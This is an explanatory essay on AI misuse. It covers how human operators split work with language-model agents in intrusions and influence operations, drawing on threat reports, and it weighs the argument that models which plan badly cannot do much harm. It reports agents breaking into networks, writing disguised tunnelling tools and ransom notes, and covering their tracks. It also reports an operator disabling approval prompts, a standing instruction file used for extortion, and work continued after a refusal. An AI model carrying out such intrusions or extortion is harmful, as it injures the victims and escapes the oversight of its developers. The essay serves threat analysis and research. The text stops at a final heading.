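# AI misuse in which people supply the plan and models carry it out

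## How people and models divide the work, and how we know

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, for example by breaking into computer networks or running deceptive political campaigns. In many cases documented by AI companies and security researchers, a person chose the goal, supplied or approved the plan and dealt with failures, while a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) carried out most of the work.

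A break-in at nine Mexican government agencies shows how unevenly people and models can divide the work. A single attacker worked from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1. According to Check Point Research, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and the AI executed 5,317 commands in response, or about five per prompt. Claude Code ran roughly 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers, SC Media reported in *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*.

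In any operation of this kind, someone or something has to do five jobs: choose the goal, break it into tasks, do the tasks, check the results, and use what the operation gained, whether by selling stolen data or by passing it to an intelligence service. Strategy is choosing goals and targets, tactics is choosing the steps towards them, and execution is carrying out those steps. The operator is the person or group directing the operation.

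Operators differ in how many of these jobs they give to the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who produced pro-Russian material for a local radio station. The operator supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and employment contracts. Anthropic inferred from the reused templates that most of the planning happened offline, before the operator prompted Claude. Claude also did some of the checking. It wrote the rubrics the operator used to score the local staff, and recommended whom to keep and whom to fire.

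Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private, delegated more to the AI. They often gave it a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and left it to examine each network, write and run scripts, and keep going until the task was complete. Very often they may not have understood the networks they were robbing. The model did most of the work of breaking the goal into tasks, which is the kind of planning at issue in the argument that models which plan badly cannot do much harm. The criminals still handled extortion and sales themselves. Across its intrusion cases, Anthropic found that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

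### Agents, intrusions and influence operations

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software connects it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. The agent issues a command, reads the result and chooses its next action, and it can repeat this loop many times before a person types anything.

Larger operations add orchestration software, which security researchers often call scaffolding. It surrounds one or more agents, hands out tasks, stores progress and moves the work from stage to stage. Anthropic tracks one Chinese-speaking espionage group as GTG-10007, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for actors it has observed abusing AI. The group used a lead agent to divide up reconnaissance and pass the pieces to many subagents working in parallel. Saved files carried target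 lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next. Operators don't have to write this software themselves, since anyone can download frameworks like PentAGI. The software may also contain an approval gate, a point where work stops until a person reviews and approves it.

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker maps the target's exposed systems and its staff. The attacker then gains initial access, often through a stolen password, a deceptive email or an unpatched software flaw. From the first compromised computer, the attacker collects more passwords and wider permissions and spreads to other machines on the network (lateral movement). The attacker finds the valuable data, copies it out of the victim's systems (exfiltration) and may leave a hidden way back in.

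Models do not help equally at every stage of an attack. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard database of attack techniques. They found that 574 accounts (69%) used the model to develop tools such as malware, which an attacker can do before accessing a victim's systems. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, but the score includes how much the model contributed, which may explain part of the gap.

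An influence operation tries to shape public opinion through deception, usually hiding who is behind it. The operator, or a paying client, picks a message and an audience. Someone then builds a front, such as invented journalists or a fake news site, produces the content, distributes it to readers and reports the results. LKM Company, a French advertising agency that Anthropic traced through its Claude account, ran about 70 fabricated news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Writing with a model takes very little effort, but the operator still has to find readers, and most of the content Anthropic identified drew little observable response from real audiences.

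### Adviser, executor, coordinator

The model can play three roles in an operation. As an adviser, it answers questions and drafts text or code, and a person carries everything out. A Russian-speaking malware developer whom OpenAI banned in 2025 used ChatGPT this way. The developer collected pieces of code from ChatGPT and probably assembled them elsewhere. ChatGPT executed none of the resulting tools, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

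When a model is an executor under direct instruction, it acts on live systems while a person decides what to attack. GTG-20006, an actor that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, had Claude run commands on victims' machines, harvest passwords and move through networks, but a person made each targeting decision.

When the model acts as a supervised coordinator, it also divides the goal into tasks, assigns them to other agents and decides what to try next. The best-known example is GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In an operation by a ShinyHunters affiliate, AI agents did nearly all of the work, which is close to the limit of this arrangement. The operation copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens (digital passes that keep a user signed in) from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

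| Job | Model as adviser | Model as executor | Model as coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Person | Person | Person |
| Breaking it into tasks | Person, with suggestions from the model | Mostly the person | Mostly the model |
| Doing the tasks | Person | Model | Model, often several agents at once |
| Checking the results | Person | Mostly the person | Model first, then the person |
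| Using what was gained | Person | Person | Person |

Real operations don't always fit neatly into the table's categories. GTG-20006 had a person choosing targets, but its scheduled jobs renewed stolen tokens and emptied victims' cloud storage with nobody involved. GTG-10007 used automated workflows against organisations around the world and kept its hands-on work for victims inside China. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious compromises in its 2026 report came from operations in which a person directed every step, so a larger role for the model does not necessarily mean a worse outcome for the victim.

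### How threat reporting grew

Most public evidence about these arrangements comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they found on their own services or in their investigations. OpenAI and Microsoft published their first joint disclosure on 14 February 2024, about five state-affiliated hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. All five used the model as an adviser. They used it to translate technical papers, look up public information, fix coding errors and draft deceptive emails. OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models gave the groups only "limited, incremental capabilities". Microsoft, in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), called AI "another productivity tool" for attackers and had identified no significant attacks that used the models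 it was monitoring.

OpenAI's May 2024 report on propaganda, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found that the company's services had not significantly increased the operators' audiences. That October, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year. By October 2025 the total was over 40 networks. OpenAI still saw operators adding AI to their existing workflows, and found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities.

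Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and Google (2026) described attackers using AI to gather information, write phishing messages and develop malware. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered seven areas of harm, from intrusions to weapons development. In most of the report's cyber cases, the model executed or orchestrated the operation.

Some of the apparent change since 2024 may come from better detection and from differences between the companies' models and customers. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. But better detection is unlikely to explain the whole change, because by 2026 companies were describing models that ran commands inside victims' networks,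 which neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had described in February 2024.

### What threat reports can and cannot show

A developer's investigation starts with activity on its own service. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious accounts through detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and open sources; investigators then review what the user was doing, identify the user where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. The logs show what a person asked for and what the model did in response. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares six sources of evidence and rates such logs the clearest and most detailed.

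The same essay points to a large gap in what logs record. They hold nothing about attackers who run a downloadable model on their own machines, and when an attacker splits the work between several providers, each provider sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that shows this problem. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it. If the user had not come back with the reports, OpenAI would probably have recorded only the refusal. The wider effort also used locally deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones, and few public reports cover the use of such models. The American Security Project's *The AI Threat Transparency Gap* reviewed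 thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American firms, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks involving their products.

Logs can also leave out part of the person's work. The radio operator in the Central African Republic planned mostly offline, and Anthropic had to infer this from templates. When an operator plans on paper or with colleagues, the developer may see only the finished instruction, so its report can overstate the model's part. Work done on another company's model has the opposite effect, causing the report to understate how much models did.

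The way the cases were selected also limits what they can show. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. Microsoft described its five groups as a sample. Such cases establish that somebody has used an arrangement, but not how common it is. The 832 accounts come closer to a count, but Guru and colleagues chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because the activity was detailed enough to classify.

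The evidence about what happened to victims is often the weakest. When OpenAI investigated a romance scam in Cambodia, it relied mainly on what the scammers typed. Their messages suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Operators also lie to their superiors. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that mostly used ChatGPT to write internal progress reports, and found that the operatives had taken credit for events they had not caused, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some had asked the model to find incidents they could plausibly claim, as CNA reported in *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Outside sources could settle some of the claims. For example, the operatives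 said they had tricked Peruvian schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and a Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event.

Developers also have a financial interest in what they report, because they gain if their models look powerful or well guarded. When Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, it published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search for signs of the same attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about this to CyberScoop and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies asking for them. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting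 AI debates in the US* exposed a campaign, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI has a stake in that subject and could hardly be neutral on it.

These interests give more reason to doubt a company's general claims, such as Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, than the details of a case, which others can check. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators of compromise for several operations, and Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributed to GTG-20006. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI linked it to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. Researchers recovered the record of the Mexican break-in from servers the attacker controlled, so the count of 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands does not depend on an AI company's account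 of its own model.

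## The argument that models which plan badly cannot do much harm

Several researchers have argued that language models cannot really plan. If they are right, it is tempting to conclude that these models cannot do much harm either, because a serious attack takes many steps in the right order. In full, the argument runs:

1. Language models retrieve and adapt known plans, but they do not reliably make new ones.
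2. Serious harm requires reliable long-range planning.
3. That planning must come from the model.

Premise 1 implies a planning ceiling, a limit on how long or unfamiliar a plan a model can reliably make. Premises 2 and 3 imply that this ceiling also limits the harm a model can do.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is the best-known defender of premise 1, but his papers do not make the rest of the argument. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith comes close to premises 2 and 3, though he was writing about AI systems that take power from people, which is a different danger from misuse.

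### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds a likely answer word by word from patterns in many training texts, whereas a database returns exactly what someone stored in it. The model's answer can therefore be new and still be a recombination of old material. Kambhampati thinks this process is very useful for generating ideas, but he denies that it is planning.

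Kambhampati distinguishes knowing about plans from making one that works. A model may know which actions exist, what each one requires and how people usually combine them. To plan, it must also put them together so that no step spoils a later one. His example is a wedding plan. A list of sensible items can pass for a plan because nobody executes the text directly, and any conflicts between the items appear only when people try to carry it out.

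Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also argued, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, that a model cannot be doing the search a hard problem demands, because it takes the same time to produce each word whether the question is easy or hard. This applies less well to newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because they can write more words for a harder problem.

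Yann LeCun reached the same conclusion for a different reason. He argued in 2022 that language models cannot plan because they predict words, not states of the world. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), this confuses a model's output with what goes on inside it. Models that play Othello or chess encode the board position in their internal activations, even though they only output moves. So a language model can represent the state of a small world, which planning requires, but this doesn't show that it plans well.

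Kambhampati came closest to making the whole argument in a joking footnote, where he suggested that if GPT-4 ever "goes rogue", people could stop it by giving it a simple planning problem. In their serious discussion, he and his colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, warning that acting without the ability to plan is "a recipe for unpleasant consequences".

That warning counts against premise 2, because an agent can do serious damage by following a bad plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail at long tasks, gives the example of an agent that drops backups too early, which can make later mistakes hard to undo. Accidents like this don't require long-range planning, so premise 2 is plausible only if it is limited to deliberate harm.

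### How a planning test works

Researchers usually test premise 1 on puzzles whose solutions a program can check. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains a large set of these puzzles, and the best known involve stacking coloured blocks. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue block and a yellow block sits on an orange one. A hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one.

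The shortest plan had four actions: lift the yellow block off the orange one, put it on the table, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the red one. GPT-4's plan had six because it also unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one, but the plan still counted as correct. A plan that started by picking up the orange block would have failed immediately because the yellow block was on top of it.

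The checking program treats the state of the world as a list of facts, such as "yellow is on orange" and "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it), facts it adds and facts it deletes. If s₀ is the starting state and a₁, …, aₙ are the actions of the plan, the program computes each new state in turn:

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ without the facts aᵢ deletes) plus the facts aᵢ adds

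The plan is valid if the preconditions of every action aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁ and every goal fact holds in sₙ, so checking it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the plan looks sensible.

A model could still produce a correct plan from memory, because the internet has a lot of text about stacking blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made disguised versions of the problems, replacing the names of the actions, objects and facts with misleading words or random strings. The rules and solutions stay the same, so a classical planner (a program that searches systematically through possible sequences of actions) does equally well on both versions. A model that works from the rules should also do about as well, while one that adapts remembered examples should do worse because it no longer has the words that would have led it to them.

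Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, isolated the effect of names by replacing those in the same 40 block problems in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 67.5% of the problems with ordinary names and 40% with every name replaced. With the names replaced, it produced more actions that were malformed or that the rules did not allow at that point, but it never refused to try.

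A drop like this shows that the model relies on familiar words, but it doesn't prove that the model was only remembering. Meaningless names may also make the rules harder to follow, as they would for a person. The test can also understate how much a model relies on memory, if the model recognises the disguised puzzle.

### PlanBench from 2022 to 2024

The early results strongly supported Kambhampati's view. On 600 problems with three to five blocks, InstructGPT-3, an early OpenAI model, solved 6.8%, and GPT-4 later solved 34.3%. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that the best ordinary language model as of September 2024, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. No ordinary model solved 5% of the disguised problems.

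They also gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguised names back into the ordinary ones. If GPT-4 could translate the names and then plan, the key should have closed much of the gap, but GPT-4 reached only 10%. This result is some of the best evidence for approximate retrieval, because unreadable names alone can hardly explain the failure.

The same paper included the first results for o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54, all of them necessarily wrong.

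*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, October 2024) reported a similar pattern on Logistics, a puzzle about moving packages by truck and plane. o1-preview solved 94% of the problems when they used ordinary names and 52% when the names were disguised. By then, Kambhampati's group still called earlier models approximate retrievers but called o1 an "approximate reasoner", so even the main defenders of premise 1 no longer applied it in full to the newest models.

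### Newer results on classical planning

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later added models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight kinds of puzzle from the International Planning Competition, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes per task. The table gives the number of tasks each system solved.

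| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner on problems with ordinary names and nearly matched it on problems with random ones. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

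Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles despite the random names, so memory may have helped it there. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved 134 of those tasks, compared with 141 under ordinary names. That drop of seven tasks was the same as its drop on the puzzles it did recognise. If recall explained most of its success, it should have lost far more tasks on the puzzles it didn't recognise.

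However, its results were uneven. On Rovers, a puzzle about directing planetary rovers, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while an older classical planner called LAMA solved 34. Classical planners also need only seconds on one processor for some of these tasks, whereas the models need clusters of specialised chips. This difference in hardware matters to an engineer choosing a planner, but it does little to support the claim that models cannot plan.

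Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined whether models find the shortest plan, which is harder than finding any valid one (*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while classical planners had difficulty at about 25. It also found shortest plans when the researchers presented the blocks as an abstract graph, but it began to fail earlier, at around 90 goal blocks.

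The model used about 47 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, which suggests that it was working through the problem one step at a time rather than retrieving a finished answer. On the largest problems, it tended to go straight from finding the shortest plan to failing completely, without first producing valid but longer plans.

The problems in that study were unusually easy to divide up, because each tower held at most one goal block and the model could clear the towers one by one. Even so, in the series that added more and more goal blocks, the model solved only about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for 21%. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, it still solved about 58% but found a shortest plan for only 10%.

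Premise 1 is therefore out of date as a general claim about language models, at least for problems whose rules and starting facts are all written down. Models still can't guarantee that a plan is correct, and most do worse when a problem uses unfamiliar names. Real intrusions also differ from these puzzles because an intruder has to discover the network's layout along the way, and defenders may change it. A high score at block-stacking therefore doesn't show that a model could plan a new kind of attack.

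### Failing at long tasks despite having a plan

Models also fail at long tasks for reasons unrelated to planning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a test that removes planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of common words. At every turn it gets a list of words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. It already has all the knowledge and instructions it needs, so any mistake is one of execution.

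*LEAD* (2026) similarly puts the strategy for solving a puzzle in the prompt. Models' accuracy still fell rapidly as the number of steps grew, even when each step was simple. The errors clustered on a few hard steps.

A poor score on a long task is therefore weak evidence for premise 1, since small errors add up over many steps even when the plan is good. For the same reason, an operator who gives an agent a good plan cannot count on the agent to finish it, so someone or something still has to catch the errors.

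### Pairing a model with an outside checker

To deal with unreliable planning, Kambhampati and his colleagues propose an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo, in which the model guesses at a plan and outside checkers, called critics, examine it. Some critics test whether the plan is correct, for example by simulating it as in the block problems. Others judge style or preference, and a language model can do some of that work.

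If a critic finds a fault, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. The feedback can be as brief as "no, try again", or it can list every fault and suggest repairs. The system releases a plan only when all the correctness critics accept it. The model may never find a correct plan, but any plan the system releases will be correct if the critics' description of the world is accurate.

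With this kind of feedback, GPT-4's success rate rose to 82% on block-stacking within 15 rounds, and to 70% on Logistics. On disguised block problems it reached only about 10%, because a checker can reject bad plans but the model still has to propose a good one, which it rarely did. In a test of travel planning, the best earlier methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time, and adding critics raised that rate about sixfold.

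Kambhampati and colleagues thought that a model could not act as its own critic. When GPT-4 checked its own answers to graph-colouring problems, its results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct answers and moved on to wrong ones. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that self-criticism improved results in later models, including on disguised block problems. The paper left out Floortile, a puzzle about painting a grid of tiles, because no existing method had much success with it. In the updated tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 of 45 Floortile tasks without an outside checker.

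LLM-Modulo poses a problem for premise 3, because it shows that a system can produce reliable plans even if the model inside it cannot. Kambhampati and colleagues saw no obvious harm to society in their proposal, "unless of course the plans are aimed at achieving malicious goals".

They deliberately kept people out of the loop that proposes and corrects plans. People help describe the world to the automated critics and clarify the problem, and then the critics take over. One reason was that complex problems would need more repeated prompting than a person could feasibly do. The attacker who broke into the Mexican agencies kept prompting for weeks, which was a lot of work but evidently feasible.

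Their other reason was the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. If a person who knows the answer keeps telling a model to try again, that person is steering it, and Kambhampati gives them the credit for the correct plan. This steering is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to measure what the model can do alone, but not for a criminal, who only needs the plan to work.

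### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined whether AI systems might permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. He put the probability of such a catastrophe at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The systems he worried about meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
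- Agentic planning: they use an internal picture of the world to work out plans that serve their objectives, and then carry those plans out.
- Strategic awareness: that picture is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Planning is on the list because Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that chooses its actions by their expected consequences has a reason to seek it. Without that kind of planning, it would not have this reason. A model that merely writes a business plan on request doesn't meet the condition, because it isn't using the plan to pursue an objective of its own.

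This supports a narrow version of the argument. If a model cannot plan, it cannot seek power in Carlsmith's sense, and so it cannot cause the catastrophe he describes. But Carlsmith also writes that systems that do not seek power "may cause a lot of harm", though he expects people to contain that harm more easily because such systems will not try to stop them.

In a misuse operation, the operator can resist attempts to stop it, so the model doesn't have to. When ChatGPT refused to plan the operation against Japan's prime minister, the operation apparently went ahead anyway. The people behind it had a stake in the outcome, which the model did not, and they had other tools.

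A system can meet Carlsmith's planning condition even if it plans only after someone gives it a task, so some of the agents in the ShinyHunters intrusions might meet it. His argument still would not cover those intrusions, because it concerns systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and the operators intended the thefts.

### When a person supplies the plan

Premise 3 is that the planning must come from the model, and one serious operation planned by a person is enough to refute it. GTG-20006 is a good example, since a person chose the targets and Claude did the hands-on work. The radio operator in the Central African Republic apparently did most of the planning before opening Claude. People did much of whatever long-range planning these operations needed.

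Neither case is much evidence for or against premise 1. When the operator supplies the plan, the logs show how well the model followed it, not whether it could have made one. They could look much the same whether Claude is an excellent planner or a very poor one.

The ShinyHunters intrusions look like better evidence against premise 1, because the AI often received only a general goal and worked out the steps itself. But an agent might accomplish much of this by adapting familiar patterns, since there are public databases of intrusion techniques and years of published case reports. Threat reports contain no test like the renaming test that could distinguish such adaptation from planning. Someone who believes that models only retrieve and adapt can therefore accept every published case, and can add that a large store of adaptable hacking knowledge is just what an inexperienced criminal lacks.

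A defender of the argument could weaken premise 3 to say that people can supply the planning, but few know how to plan a serious intrusion, so misuse will remain rare. This shortage would limit the number of capable operators, but not what each of them can do with a model. The weaker premise also depends on how much planning the person has to contribute.

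## Giving the model a plan through standing instructions and prompts

How much planning a person has to do depends partly on how they give the plan to the agent. An operator can write guidance once, in a file the agent reads at the start of every session, or type instructions as the work goes on. A 2025 extortion campaign is a well-documented example of using a standing file. The operator who broke into the Mexican agencies mostly typed prompts but also had a file.

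### An instruction file for extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a cybercriminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and then demanded money to keep it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

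Claude Code automatically loads a file named CLAUDE.md from the folder it is working in. Programmers normally use the file to record how they like to work, so they don't have to repeat it every session. Claude reads the file as guidance and works out what it means for the task at hand, so the same file can lead to different commands on different networks, whereas a script runs the same lines every time.

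GTG-2002's file contained a cover story, the criminal's preferred methods of attack and a scheme for ranking targets. Anthropic published a simulated version with the details removed. It has sections on finding user accounts and collecting passwords, a seven-step checklist for each new network, and reminders to stay hidden and create few files. This advice is general and could apply to almost any victim.

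The operator gave the specifics in individual requests. In a simulated summary of one session, the operator supplied access details for a company's network, asked Claude to find valuable systems and turn the access into money, and told it to move on to the next victim when it finished. The operator had also switched off confirmations, which removed a simple approval step.

Claude then worked at every stage of the attacks. It scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to connect from outside, and sorted the possible entry points by country and technology. During live intrusions it identified the most important servers, extracted passwords and advised on gaining wider permissions. It also wrote disguised versions of a tool for tunnelling into networks, and suggested new ways to hide them when the first attempts failed. The data it extracted and sorted included bank details,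 patient records and export-controlled documents.

Claude's part in the extortion was unusual because criminals have mostly handled extortion themselves. It analysed the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited their exact finances and the regulations that applied to their industry. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says some were higher. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the individuals named in it. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid, so its account doesn't show whether Claude chose the amounts well.

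### Who made the decisions

In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that the file was only a guide, and that the operation used Claude to make "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the extortion demands. Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described the earlier case differently, writing that "humans were very much still in the loop, directing the operations".

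Both statements can be true, because directing an operation leaves many decisions to whoever carries it out. If strategy means choosing goals and targets, then deciding how to enter a network is tactical, and so is deciding which files to copy once the goal is extortion. The operator had chosen extortion as the goal and narrowed the choice of data. In another simulated summary, the operator's requests included finding financial systems and obtaining citizens' records.

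It is harder to tell whether the operator or Claude made the decisions about the ransom. A simulated profit plan lists four ways of making money and recommends an order in which to try them, as an adviser would for someone who makes the final choice. But if the operator always accepted the recommendation, Claude was making the decision in practice. Anthropic did not report how often the operator accepted, changed or rejected Claude's proposals.

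In August Anthropic also said that AI had made strategic decisions about targeting. This claim is the hardest to reconcile with the November account. Claude's scans produced candidates, but the scheme for ranking them came from the operator's file, and the operator began intrusions with VPN access that was already compromised. On the published evidence, Claude applied the operator's criteria to a long list of possible victims, which is important work but falls short of choosing whom to attack and why.

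The August report warned that agents had begun to carry out attacks, not just advise on them. The November report presented GTG-1002, in which people mainly approved major steps, as an escalation. GTG-2002 looks closely supervised by comparison.

### The Mexican breach

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, recovered the record of the Mexican campaign and published its first findings in February 2026 and a technical report in April. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) summarises the technical report. The victims were the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, Mexico City's civil registry and health department, four state governments and Monterrey's water utility.

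The operator began preparing in November 2025, about a month before the first major intrusions, and had prewritten prompts and a set of approved command patterns. According to Gambit, the stolen data included 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million civil records. The operator also built a tool that looked up taxpayers in the government's live systems, and used it to forge tax certificates containing real data.

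Several of the bodies disputed this account. The electoral institute said it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). SC Media reported that the tax authority also dismissed the alleged breach. However, Gambit gave a specific list of what the attacker took from Jalisco, including 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims.

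Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) covers several AI-assisted operations. Investigators discovered all of them through the attackers' own mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, never through the victims' defences, so a victim that noticed nothing may still have lost data. Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first findings. But the case does not depend on Gambit alone, because Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

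The security company Trend Micro also found conversations between the attacker and the agent on a server the attacker had left exposed. The conversations describe break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January, according to Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*. So the denials cast more doubt on how much the attacker took from particular bodies than on whether the campaign happened. Some of the largest numbers are estimates of what the attacker could have reached. At the electoral institute, for example, Gambit counted 13,800 stolen voter card records and estimated that tens of millions were accessible.

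### Five commands for every prompt

Gambit's counts of 1,088 prompts, 5,317 commands and 34 sessions give three averages:

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per prompt | 5,317 ÷ 1,088 | about 4.9 |
| Prompts per session | 1,088 ÷ 34 | 32 |
| Commands per session | 5,317 ÷ 34 | about 156 |

When an operator types 32 prompts in a session and the agent runs 156 commands, the operator is clearly paying attention and the agent is carrying out most of the work. The averages don't show who did the planning, because they count a brief "continue" the same as a page of detailed instructions. They also don't show how the commands were spread across the prompts. If 31 prompts led to one command each and the last led to 125, the session would have the same average as one in which every prompt led to about five.

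Commands vary just as much. One may list the files in a folder, while another starts a large program. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, describes a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote for the campaign, with 49 modules for tasks such as mapping networks and collecting passwords. A high number of commands can also be a sign that something isn't working. Gambit found that Claude edited one script eight times in seven minutes to get it working.

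The ratio can even rise when a person plans more, because a detailed standing file reduces the need for further prompts. Early in the campaign, the Mexican operator put a long penetration-testing cheat sheet into CLAUDE.md, which later sessions loaded automatically. After gaining full control of a civil registry server, Claude copied stored password data and covered its tracks without being prompted to do either. Check Point Research found these actions consistent with the cheat sheet. They would look like Claude's own initiative to someone who read only the prompts.

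Gambit's figure of about 75% is the share of remote command execution that came from Claude Code. Dividing 5,317 by 0.75 would give a correct total of about 7,100 commands run by the attackers only if all 5,317 ran remotely, and Claude Code can also run commands on its user's own machine. The percentage also doesn't show whether a person or Claude came up with a command, because either can run commands that the other proposed.

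It is not certain how many people wrote the prompts. Gambit described a single operator, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* referred to a small group. A group may also have planned some of the campaign offline, as the radio operator in the Central African Republic apparently did.

### What the conversations show about direction

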